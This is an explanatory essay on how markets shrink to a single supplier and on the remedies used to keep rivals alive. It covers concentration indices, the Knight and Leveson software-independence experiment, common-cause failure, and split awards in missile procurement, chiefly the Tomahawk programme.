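# Keeping several independent suppliers alive: what has been tried and whether it worked

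## Why markets shrink to one supplier, and the tools used against it

Some markets are winner-take-most, meaning that the leading supplier tends to pull further ahead until its rivals are marginal. Buyers, governments and communities of users have tried many times to stop this. Armed forces have divided orders between two manufacturers, courts have split dominant companies into separately owned firms, and regulators have made network owners carry their competitors' traffic. The same problem has now arisen among frontier AI developers, the firms that train general-purpose models at or near the best capability available.

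The top 1 percent of American corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by 2018, according to Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), who reconstructed the series from tax statistics in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. These figures cover the whole economy, so they provide little evidence about any one market. For example, a chain that opens shops in new towns raises national concentration while giving each town another shop. Kwon and colleagues draw no conclusion about market power from the figures. A 2023 Becker Friedman Institute research brief on an earlier version of the work, also titled *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, reports that concentration rose most in industries and periods of growing technological intensity. This is consistent with economies of scale, though the economists found the precise cause hard to identify.

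### Five forces that reduce the number of suppliers

A newspaper pays its reporters the same salaries whether it sells ten thousand copies or a million. Such fixed costs, which do not vary with output, limit how many firms a market can hold, because firms enter only until the next one could not earn back its fixed costs. On this simple account, a larger market should have room for more firms, and a large enough market for a great many.

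A growing market often does not make room for many more suppliers. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, a 1991 study of food and drink industries, explains why. In some industries, a firm can make its product more attractive by spending more on advertising, research or plant, without adding much to the cost of each unit. The reward for outspending rivals grows with the market. The fixed cost of competing therefore rises too, so the extra customers never support many more firms.

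*Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson 2000) restates Sutton's result as a condition on payoffs. Let S be buyers' total spending in the market. Suppose that a firm which spends K times as much as any rival on fixed outlays can count on earning at least a fraction δ of S. If the largest firm has a share s of the market, no firm can spend more than sS on fixed outlays without making a loss. An outsider could therefore outspend them all for at most KsS and collect at least δS. This would be profitable if s were below δ/K, so the largest firm's share must be at least δ/K. With K = 2 and δ = 0.4, that minimum is 20 percent, whether buyers spend one billion dollars or a hundred billion, because δ/K does not depend on S.

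This result gives only a minimum for the leader's share, which may be far higher. The argument also allows for three or four strong firms competing hard. Ellickson found roughly that pattern in American cities, where the lower limit on the combined share of the four biggest supermarket chains stayed above 30 percent however large the city. For small grocery stores, which compete mainly on location, the limit fell below 10 percent.

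Newspaper markets are much more concentrated than restaurant markets. In *Product Quality and Market Size*, Berry and Waldfogel (2002) found an average of 3.2 daily papers in each of 283 American metropolitan areas, but circulation was so uneven that these markets were as concentrated as if they had 1.8 papers of equal size. The average area had about 470 restaurants, equivalent by the same measure to 165 of equal size. A better newspaper costs more to write but hardly more to print, so it can match a poorer rival's price and take its readers. Restaurants must spend more on each meal to improve quality, which leaves room for cheaper competitors. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, also found support for most of Sutton's predictions across a wider range of industries.

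Experience, as well as size, can lower a producer's unit cost. An aircraft maker builds its hundredth airframe more cheaply than its tenth because workers and managers have found better ways to do the job. Economists call this fall in unit cost a learning curve, and usually measure it by how much cost changes each time cumulative output doubles. If cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, a firm that has built eight times as many units as its rival has about half the rival's unit cost (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). It can then underprice the rival, win the next order and move further ahead.

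Learning by doing does not necessarily lead to monopoly. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988), in *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies*, identified some conditions under which one firm takes over and others under which competition persists. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, worked out when the leader becomes more likely to win each next sale. But learning curves eventually flatten, so a follower that keeps selling reaches the same low cost. For this reason, Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2007), in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics*, found that learning alone did not produce lasting dominance in their model.

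They did find it when they allowed firms to forget. Skilled staff leave and production lines stand idle, so a firm's costs rise again if it makes too few sales. At moderate rates of forgetting, the leader has good reason to cut its price, since each order it wins preserves its own know-how and denies its rival practice. This can lead to near-monopoly. The finding matters to any buyer who wants a second source, meaning another firm qualified to supply the same item or a substitute. A second source that gets no orders for five years may still exist but no longer be much good at the work.

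A telephone is useless to its only owner and more useful with each person who joins the network. Network effects can also be indirect. People buy the computer that others buy because programmers write more software for it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, showed that buyers' expectations can decide the outcome. In their model, a buyer pays for the product itself and for the value its network adds, which depends on the number of users. Buyers have to guess that number before buying, so a firm that everyone expects to fail cannot charge anything for its network.

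Let A be the most that any buyer would pay, above the cost of production, for the product with no network, and let v(x) be the value to each user of a network of x users. A sole supplier sells x = (A + v(x))/2 units. If v(x) is at least as large as A at that level of sales, a rival that buyers expect to sell nothing cannot make a single profitable sale, so one firm can supply the whole market. With the same costs and tastes, several firms can share the market if buyers expect them to.

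Compatibility removes this fragility. If a customer of one firm can call the customers of all the others, each firm offers the whole network, and in the Katz and Shapiro model identical firms then divide the market equally. Large firms therefore tend to resist compatibility, while small ones tend to favour it. Klemperer (2005) writes in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that when products are incompatible, entry against an established network is often nearly impossible.

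Learning and network effects are both forms of what economists call increasing returns, where a technology becomes better to adopt as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard account of where this leads. Suppose that two technologies compete and two kinds of user arrive in random order. For illustration, say one kind gets a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, the other gets 8 from A and 10 from B, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first everyone picks the technology they naturally prefer, so the lead shifts at random. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the people who prefer B do better with A, and from then on nobody chooses B.

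Chance determines the winner here, so the better technology can lose. Delay also raises the subsidy needed to change the outcome. While A and B are level, a subsidy of 1 to each adopter of B could easily be enough. Once A leads by 100, the subsidy would have to exceed 8 to win over even B's own supporters. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), makes the same point with drivers choosing a side of the road. Once nearly all of them keep to one side, small inducements for individuals to switch are likely to fail.

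The model leaves out a good deal, including firms that own the technologies and set their prices. Real firms sell at a loss to win early customers. Economists also dispute how often inferior products have won. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Klemperer notes that Liebowitz and Margolis have contested both that history and the general importance of network effects, though he thinks their view on network effects is probably a minority one.

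Switching costs come from investments a customer has made in one seller. Closing a bank account takes time, new software takes learning, and a frequent flyer loses points by flying with a competitor. A newcomer that needs to take customers from established firms must compensate those customers for switching, so switching costs tend to keep new suppliers out. But they can help smaller suppliers already in the market. A firm with many captive customers earns more by charging them high prices than by chasing new ones, so smaller firms pick up the new customers and, as Klemperer points out, large shares tend to shrink. Switching costs are more dangerous when combined with network effects. Chen modelled the two together and found that switching costs can make a market that firms would have shared tip to a single winner.

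The last force is one company's control of something its rivals need. If one company owns the only telephone wires into a town's houses, nobody else can sell telephone service there without laying a second set or getting permission to use the first. Patents, mineral deposits and large collections of data can have the same effect when rivals have no substitute.

### Three reasons for wanting several suppliers

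A market with one supplier can still give buyers a good price, because firms may compete fiercely to become that supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer, says this "competition for the market" can sometimes replace ordinary competition. Whether a buyer should pay to keep a second firm in business therefore depends on what the buyer needs that firm for.

The usual aim of keeping several suppliers is lower prices and faster improvement. The first few competitors seem to matter most. Ellickson describes research on isolated rural markets in which Bresnahan and Reiss found that, once there were three to five firms, further entry stopped intensifying price competition. In Ellickson's own data, supermarkets build larger stores with a wider selection when they face strong rivals nearby. A dominant firm has less need to improve. Klemperer describes a company that everyone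 expects could win back any customers it lost. Buyers choose it for that reason, and it may never have to produce its best work.

Price competition between suppliers does not guarantee continued supply. A hospital that buys a drug from two makers wants the second to be able to deliver when the first has a fire. But two makers may undercut each other every month and still buy the same ingredient from the same plant, in which case one accident there stops both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables several suppliers together. Spare capacity also matters, because a small second supplier cannot quickly replace a large one.

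American procurement law treats saving money and securing supply as separate reasons for supporting an alternative supplier. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or maintaining alternative sources* (2026) lets an agency exclude a firm from a contract in order to create or preserve another source. If the agency's reason is that competition will probably reduce overall cost, it must estimate the saving and explain how it got the figure. It need not show any saving if it has another permitted reason, such as having a producer available in a national emergency or ensuring continuous supply. Congress has given defence agencies a similar power in the U.S. Code's *Exclusion of particular source or restriction of solicitation to small business concerns*.

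Those grounds do not include avoiding dependence on one firm's decisions. A sole supplier with reliable factories and fair prices can still change its terms, drop a product or refuse a customer. Klemperer mentions Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. To be protected from such decisions, a customer needs a separately controlled supplier that it can actually switch to. A second factory owned by the same company would maintain supply after a fire but would not protect customers from the management's decisions.

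### The tools, and what each one acts on

A buyer with enough purchasing power can act alone. It can split its orders between two firms, which mainly addresses the learning curve by giving both firms practice, but leaves each with less volume over which to spread its fixed costs. It can also fund a rival directly, paying for a plant or development programme that the rival could not otherwise afford. This helps with the rival's fixed costs, but the rival must still find its own customers.

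Other tools need the force of law. A breakup is a court or government order dividing one firm into separately owned firms. It ends one owner's control, including control of a scarce input if the order places that input under separate ownership, but fixed costs and network effects remain and may concentrate the market again. A divestiture, the forced sale of part of a firm, can give a competitor working factories, brands and customers, sparing it much of the fixed cost of starting from nothing and some of the switching costs of winning buyers one at a time. An access mandate addresses network effects and scarce inputs by making a dominant firm let rivals use its network, interfaces, data or patents. Klemperer recommends that policymakers lean cautiously towards compatibility for this reason. Rules that let customers keep their telephone number or take their data when they switch supplier also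 reduce switching costs.

Where there is no large buyer or regulator, people who care about variety can try to persuade users to choose a less popular supplier. This is an attempt to change the expectations behind network effects, but users still bear the switching costs. Arthur's analysis gives some reason to doubt that persuasion will achieve much once one supplier is far ahead.

Each tool also suits some aims better than others. An access mandate may lower prices quickly, but every rival that uses the leader's network loses service when that network fails, and remains exposed to whatever terms the leader can impose. Splitting orders between two factories protects much better against a stoppage, but may cost more than using one.

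The forces that shrink a market to one supplier continue after an order is signed or a contract awarded, so the number of suppliers on that day is a poor measure of success. A better measure is whether the rivals still exist years later and remain capable and independent. A firm may keep its name and its contract after its best engineers have left, or it may make an excellent product but belong to the company it was supposed to compete with.

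## Deciding how many suppliers are needed and whether they are independent

A buyer needs fewer suppliers to get a lower price than to keep receiving goods after a factory fire. For price alone, two may be enough if each can fill the whole order with much the same product. Either can then win the business by bidding slightly less, so both have reason to bid low. But two firms can also learn not to compete for each other's customers, and if one goes bankrupt, the other has a monopoly. In the rural markets that Ellickson describes, further entry stopped increasing price competition after three to five firms, so a buyer concerned only with price has little reason to pay for a sixth.

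For supply to continue after the loss of any one supplier, the others must have enough capacity to meet demand. Suppose hospitals use 100 cases of a drug a day. With two suppliers, each must be able to produce all 100, so half of the total capacity normally stands idle. With three equal suppliers, each needs capacity for 50, and with five, each needs 25. In general, n equal suppliers each need capacity for 1/(n − 1) of demand. Adding suppliers therefore reduces the idle capacity that someone has to pay for, but each one adds its own fixed costs. If suppliers differ in size, the others must be able to meet demand without the largest. If they need six months to raise output, hospitals need enough stock to cover those months.

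For protection against one company's decisions, two separately controlled suppliers can be enough.

### Measuring concentration

Counting firms ignores differences in their size. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the usual way to account for them. It adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent give 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. According to the US Department of Justice's explanation of the measure, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition agencies generally consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

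A score of 4,200 is hard for most people to interpret, so in 1969 the economist Morris Adelman proposed converting the index into a number of firms. This effective number of suppliers is one divided by the index, with shares written as fractions. In the example, the index is 0.42, so the effective number is about 2.4. The market has four suppliers but is as concentrated as one with 2.4 firms of equal size. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) points out that an index of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms.

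Squaring gives large firms most of the weight. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, leaving three firms, the index would rise only to 4,400 and the effective number would fall from 2.4 to 2.3. If the leader bought one of them instead, three firms would still remain, but the index would rise to 5,400 and the effective number would fall to 1.9.

The index has a theoretical link to prices, but only under narrow assumptions. If firms sell an identical product and each chooses its output assuming the others will not change theirs, the industry's margin (revenue minus variable costs, as a fraction of revenue) equals the index divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent). With an index of 0.42 and an elasticity of 2, the margin is 21 percent. With five equal firms, the index is 0.20 and the margin is 10 percent. Adajar and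 colleagues warn that the link weakens in industries with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, such as digital products, where firms may need a large margin to break even. The index can also fail to reflect the effect of a small firm whose low prices limit what the big ones can charge.

Even the direction of a trend can depend on the formula. *The Anatomy of Concentration* (Ahern, Kong and Yan, 2024) compares three ways of counting effective firms. In the example, a plain count gives 4, the inverse of the index gives 2.4, and a measure from information theory that gives equal weight to the number of firms and the evenness of their shares gives 3.0. In the paper's data on American employment, the inverse index for the average national industry fell from 46.8 effective firms in 1990 to about 30 by 2015–2020, while the evenly weighted measure rose from 650 to 693. A target written as an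 effective number therefore has to specify its formula, which here is the inverse of the index.

None of these numbers measures spare capacity. In the example, losing the leader removes 60 percent of supply, and the other three firms would have to multiply their output by 2.5 to replace it. The numbers also don't reflect shared dependence. Suppose the two largest firms get a vital ingredient from one plant, and the other two each have their own. The shares by plant are then 80, 10 and 10 percent, and the effective number falls to 1.5.

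### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software allows an unusually clean test of whether separate producers fail independently, because a tester can run every version on the same inputs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority's answer is accepted. Airbus ran two separately written programs in the wing-flap controls of its A310. The expected gain depended on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

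Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed, and they told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for every program so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. All 27 passed and then ran on a million more random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had been tested on several million cases.

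Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1 percent. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's failure rate p₁, p₂ and so on, and worked out how often failures should coincide by chance. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

P₁ is the sum of the probabilities of the 27 ways in which exactly one version can fail, so two or more fail with probability P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures are independent, the expected number of coincident failures over n cases is nP, with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, puts the expected number at about 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, which is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number,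 when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students had not copied from one another. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and in all 37 cases the first version failed too. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone make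 mistakes in the same places.

### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected strongly. They said that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that a disciplined version of the method would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own later experiment had found hardly any identical faults.

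Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that their programs had failed on average in 0.07 percent of cases, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 cases were used only to decide which programs to admit to the experiment, and the students had also done their own testing. The later UCLA study had a 64-page specification that laid down algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less room to differ. It had also counted identical faults, but independence concerns failures on the same input, which different faults can also cause. Most persuasively, a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had also rejected independence. The group had analysed 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one that UCLA favoured.

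Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the quality of the programs and the isolation of the programmers. The dispute over what counts as a failure is harder to settle. One critic argued that when most versions go wrong in different ways, the system produces no majority and so no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has still failed. That is right for an aircraft that must keep flying, but less clearly right for a railway. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two programs and turned the signals red, the safe outcome, whenever the programs disagreed.

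Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had used students and one small program, and that the result might not apply to other programmers or programs. They also did not say that diversity was useless. By their figures, a majority vote among three versions cut failures from about 700 per million cases to about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the same vote would have cut failures to about one per million.

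Similar mistakes recur in code written by AI models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment and counted 429 coincident failures, where 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* that voting delivered less than half the gain it would have if failures were independent. Separately written clients for the Ethereum network have also shared bugs.

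### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each of three suppliers has a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the probability that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million years. Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's failures come from something that stops all three, such as a strike at the only port. This shared event has a probability of 0.001. Each supplier also has a 0.009 chance of failing on its own, but the probability that all three do so in the same year is less than one in a million. The probability of losing all three is therefore almost exactly 0.001, or once in a thousand years. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the shared fraction.

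Spending money to reduce shared causes of failure can protect a buyer more than spending it on another supplier. If suppliers fail independently, adding a third to two makes a total stoppage a hundred times rarer. If a tenth of failures are shared, the third supplier reduces the probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and a fourth achieves practically nothing. Cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth, perhaps by arranging a second port, makes a total stoppage about ten times rarer with the same three suppliers. Even if only one failure in ten thousand is shared, a total stoppage is about twice as likely as it would be if the three suppliers failed independently.

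The model is crude because it ignores events that would disable two of the three suppliers or leave all of them running at half speed. A bigger problem is that nobody can observe three suppliers for long enough to measure the shared fraction. Butler and Finelli make this point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft require.

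A buyer can still look for shared causes of failure directly, by tracing each supplier's ingredients, tools, power, transport, software licences and lenders back a stage or two to find any common sources. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers already do something like this, because duplicate parts alone have not always prevented failures. They mention an aircraft that crashed when one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

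### Judging whether an effort succeeded

The tests below guard against the commonest ways of mistaking a failed programme for a success.

| Test | What to examine | A misleading success |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Whether the rival still sells in this market five or ten years on | It keeps its name but only services old equipment |
| Share and capacity | Its share of sales, and how much demand could be met without the leader | It wins many small orders but could not fill a large one |
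| Capability | Whether its current product can win an order that nobody reserved for it | It still makes a product that customers have moved on from |
| Independence | Its owners, and the inputs it has in common with the leader | Two brands rely on one plant |
| Survival after support ends | Its sales once the subsidies, reserved orders or legal protections stop | It closes the following year |
| Cost | All extra spending and lost economies of scale, less any price cuts | The accounts include the subsidy but leave out the higher unit costs |

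How much each test matters depends on the purpose. A defence ministry may be willing to support a second factory forever, so the annual cost matters a great deal to it and survival without support matters little. A court that breaks up a company usually hopes to end its involvement, so survival without support matters more.

A rival that passes every test might have done so without help. Suppose its share rises from 15 to 25 percent during five years of subsidy. If it was already gaining two points a year, the subsidy may have made no difference. Measuring the programme's effect means comparing the result with what would have happened in the same market without it. Nobody can observe that, so an analyst has to estimate it from the earlier trend or from a similar market where no one intervened. Both methods can mislead, particularly when technology is changing fast.

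Studying only the programmes that someone chose to support adds a further bias, because buyers tend to back a second supplier where orders are large and a competent firm is available. In a hypothetical set of 100 markets, 50 have a strong second supplier and 50 have a weak one. Without support, 70 percent of the strong suppliers and 20 percent of the weak ones would survive, and support raises each rate by five percentage points. If buyers support 40 of the strong suppliers and 10 of the weak, 65 percent of the supported suppliers survive, against 30 percent of the rest. Support therefore appears to add 35 points instead of five.

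The bias can also make remedies look worse than they are, because governments tend to break up or regulate firms whose dominance is already severe. In the invented example, comparing strong rivals with strong ones and weak rivals with weak ones would recover the true five points, but real analysts seldom know as much about a rival's strength as the buyer who picked it. They learn more from close decisions, such as when a ministry narrowly rejected a second supplier or a regulator almost blocked a merger.

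## Splitting orders between two suppliers: what it costs

An American weapons programme usually has one real competition, near its start. Several firms bid to develop a missile, and the winner then sells it to the armed forces without a rival for up to twenty years. Dual sourcing, which means deliberately buying from two suppliers at once, continues the competition into production. Johnstone (2024) lists nine missiles, including the Sidewinder, the Sparrow and the Tomahawk, whose developer had to compete with a second manufacturer for a variable share of output. Most of the evidence on what dual sourcing costs comes from such missiles, though armed forces have also split orders for jet engines.

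### How a split award works

A buyer first needs another firm that can make the item. Under the leader-follower method, the developer hands over its drawings and manufacturing instructions, and a second firm, the follower, learns to build the same item. The follower typically gets about two years of orders without bidding for them, so that it can practise, according to *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition for Major Weapon Systems* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses. The buyer can instead accept a rival design that fits the same space and does the same job. It costs more to develop, but it gives some protection against a design flaw, which two factories working from the same drawings would share.

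Developers have little reason to train a competitor. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a study by Birkler and Large for the research organisation RAND, describes how officials tried to find second sources for the parts of American cruise missiles. When the engine maker, Williams International, was reluctant to license its design, officials threatened to start developing a new engine. Williams eventually accepted a second producer in return for a 12 percent fee on every engine the second producer made. Litton, which made the navigation unit, refused to license the most important components to anyone except another division of Litton. Officials agreed, so Litton controlled both of the plants that shared the work.

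Once both firms are ready, the buyer asks each to quote prices for several shares of the year's quantity, for example 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. It then compares the combinations that add up to the full order. The cheaper bidder normally gets the larger share, and the other gets enough work to keep its production line open. Economists call this a split award, meaning one purchase divided between two suppliers in shares set by their bids or performance. The firms bid again the following year, and near the end of production the buyer may give all the remaining work to one of them.

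### The cost of divided experience

Splitting an order gives each firm less practice, so each moves more slowly down its learning curve. In the cumulative-average form of the curve, the average cost of a firm's first N units is

A(N) = aNᵇ,

where a is the cost of the first unit and b is the base-2 logarithm of the curve's slope. On a 90 percent curve, b is about −0.15, and average cost falls by 10 percent each time N doubles.

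Suppose a buyer needs 1,000 missiles and neither firm has made any. On a 90 percent learning curve, if one firm could make them all at an average cost of $900,000, two firms making 500 each would have an average cost of $1 million, or 11 percent more. Competition must therefore cut the price by 10 percent, from $1 million to $900,000, to match the single-supplier price, even before start-up costs. On an 80 percent curve, the split costs 25 percent more and competition must cut the price by 20 percent. Uneven shares help only a little. On the 90 percent curve, a 70:30 split costs 10 percent more than a single supplier.

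Bringing in the follower late raises the extra cost of splitting the order. On the same 90 percent curve, if the developer has already built 500 missiles when the buyer divides the next 1,000 equally, the split costs about 17 percent more than buying all 1,000 from the developer. The developer has already built its expensive early units, and the follower still has to build its own. A good transfer of know-how reduces this extra cost by letting the follower start partway down the curve.

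Two factories also mean two sets of overheads and smaller discounts on materials. The firms can avoid some of this loss by buying specialised parts from the same vendor, but then nobody competes to supply those parts and both firms depend on one source. If the buyer needs more missiles than one factory can make, it has to pay for a second factory anyway.

Competition has to recover these costs by removing waste or reducing profit. The waste can be large. At one factory that Birkler and Large visited in 1986, a programme with no competitor had 30 support engineers, while a comparable competitive programme had three.

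### Why two bidders may not compete

A supplier that is guaranteed a share of the order even if it loses has less reason to bid low. Boger, Greer and Liao (1989), in *Competition in Defense Acquisition*, call such a firm a "happy loser". They show one contractor's disguised bids. Its price for 20 percent of the order was far above what its earlier costs implied. Its unit price rose again for shares of 70 and 80 percent, though larger quantities should have been cheaper per unit, and its second-year bids were higher than its first-year bids even after adjustment for inflation.

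The high prices for the largest shares of the order may result from the second supplier's limited capacity. If the buyer pays for only a small second plant, its owner cannot bid to supply most of the order, so the developer has a monopoly on the largest shares. A second plant big enough to make the whole order would restore competition, but half the total capacity would then stand idle.

Two firms can also keep prices high without an agreement between them, which economists call tacit collusion. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) analyses bidding between firms that know each other's costs. Suppose each firm could make a whole order for $100 million or half of it for $45 million, perhaps because a full order would require overtime. If the buyer always chose a single winner, the firms would undercut each other until the price fell to $100 million. If the buyer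 allows a split, each can ask $55 million for half and $110 million for the whole. Each then earns $10 million from its half, and the buyer pays $110 million for work that costs the firms $90 million. Neither firm has a reason to undercut, because taking the whole order with a bid just under $110 million would earn it slightly less than $10 million.

The problem remains when each firm knows only its own costs. The price of a split is the sum of two bids, so either firm can block it by asking too much for its part. In *Coordination in split award auctions*, Anton and Yao (1992) found an equilibrium in which the firms' price for a split does not depend on their actual costs, so an efficient firm bids no lower for its part than an inefficient one.

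If producing half the order costs more than half as much as producing the whole, undercutting becomes profitable and this arrangement collapses. But it can survive if the buyer is willing to pay extra to have two suppliers. Suppose half the order costs $55 million to produce, the whole costs $100 million, and the buyer would pay an extra $20 million for two suppliers. Each firm can ask $65 million for half and $110 million for the whole. The buyer accepts the split at $130 million, which is $30 million more than it would pay in a winner-take-all contest, even though it values having two suppliers at only $20 million.

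*Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) derives this effect and compares it with three years of bids for an American missile. In the first year, one firm offered to make the whole order for $404 million (prices are rescaled for confidentiality). The buyer instead gave that firm 86 percent of the order and its rival 14 percent, for a total of $500 million. By the third year, the combined prices for four ways of dividing the order were within half a percent of each other, and all were about 12 percent above the lowest offer for the whole. Anton and colleagues think both firms had learned that the buyer would pay for a split, and had raised their bids because of it. Even if the firms were tacitly coordinating, the total price of the same quantity fell by 22 percent between the second and third years.

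A buyer can respond by setting a maximum price for a split. If the bids exceed it, the buyer can still choose one firm, whereas a price limit in a winner-take-all contest may leave it with nothing. Dominy and colleagues recommend more lopsided shares and a credible threat to give nothing to a firm that bids far too high. That threat is hard to believe when everyone knows the buyer needs both firms to survive. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions* uses game theory and likewise finds that the shares, the number of rounds and the quantity in each round can determine whether competition lowers or raises bids.

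### When splitting pays over repeated purchases

A buyer that gives this year's whole order to the cheapest bidder may have only one bidder next year. Klotz and Chatterjee (1995), in *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, modelled this problem with two successive purchases, where suppliers learn from production and face a cost to enter the competition. Splitting the order can attract more than one firm and gives each some experience. Klotz and Chatterjee found that splitting lowers the total expected cost in some cases but not all.

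Buyers often have a stronger incentive to split orders if they cannot commit to a long contract, or if suppliers cannot lower their early bids to reflect the profits they expect later. American defence buyers often have trouble committing because Congress approves spending each year. Dominy and colleagues also describe experiments by Lewis and Yildirim in which buyers could save money over time by rotating purchases among suppliers, even when that meant paying more in the current round.

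The prospect of a competitor may lower prices. *Second sourcing and the experience curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a developer that produces first and then bids against a second source for the remaining units. Two of the studies Dominy and colleagues discuss found that a sole supplier's last price before a competition was typically lower than its learning curve predicted.

### The Tomahawk missile

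In the best-documented case, General Dynamics built the Tomahawk missile's airframe and McDonnell Douglas built its guidance system. In the early 1980s, the government's programme office wanted each firm to learn the other's work and build complete missiles. Negotiations moved slowly until officials established that they could bring in a third company. The office guaranteed each firm 30 percent of every annual order and had them compete for the other 40 percent. The firms paid for their own tooling and recovered the money through missile prices.

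Competition officially started with the order for fiscal year 1985, but General Dynamics hardly lowered its prices for three years. McDonnell Douglas then won 60 percent of the 1987 order by bidding about 15 percent less than General Dynamics. General Dynamics cut its airframe price by 35 percent and won 70 percent of the 1988 order, and McDonnell Douglas regained the larger share in 1989 by bidding 37 percent below its own 1987 price. Both firms competed for the larger share even though each was guaranteed 30 percent of the order. The average price of a missile, adjusted for inflation, fell from $1.04 million in 1985 to $0.56 million in 1989.

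The programme office had forecast that dual sourcing would pay for itself after 500 to 600 missiles, but Birkler and Large put the actual figure at about 1,400. Estimates of the total saving ranged from General Dynamics's $433 million to the programme office's $1.5 billion. The Naval Center for Cost Analysis estimated $630 million, which was worth only $270 million in 1989 dollars after discounting for the delay.

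General Dynamics argued that the Navy could have saved $189 million at lower cost by accepting the fixed-price offer the company made in 1985 to supply everything. The programme office agreed with the arithmetic but replied that the company had made the offer only because it had a rival. General Dynamics later bid well below its projection of what it would have charged as sole supplier, which supports the programme office's view.

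Birkler and Large give four reasons for the programme's success. Bringing in a second producer cost less than 2 percent of projected production costs, the orders were large, and officials managed the competition well. General Dynamics had also forecast that its costs as sole supplier would fall slowly, along a 91.6 percent learning curve. This forecast made savings easy to demonstrate, but it doesn't explain why prices fell.

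### Why the cost studies disagree

To estimate savings, analysts usually fit a learning curve to the sole supplier's earlier prices, extend it, and treat the extension as what the firm would have charged without a competitor. Small changes in the slope greatly change the estimate. The Tomahawk office used a slope of 87.1 percent. Fitting the curve to all four years before competition, instead of only the first two, gives 86.1 percent and removes about $500 million of the estimated savings.

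Many missiles with one supplier have had steeper cost curves than either. Boeing's air-launched cruise missile had no second producer, yet after 1,600 missiles its unit cost was 15 percent of the first unit's, compared with 23 percent for the Tomahawk. This suggests that the assumed Tomahawk curve understated how fast a sole supplier's costs would fall. It does not prove that one supplier was cheaper, because Boeing had won its early orders in a competition, and a McDonnell Douglas executive objected that the Tomahawk was more complicated.

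Boger and colleagues' figures show a 25 percent loss on the Sparrow AIM-7F missile, but a 2009 review by Arena and Birkler, cited by Dominy and colleagues, lists it among the biggest savings. The missile's developer seems to have kept prices artificially high until the second supplier arrived. An analyst who assumes those prices would have stayed high without competition will find a much larger saving than one who assumes they would have fallen anyway.

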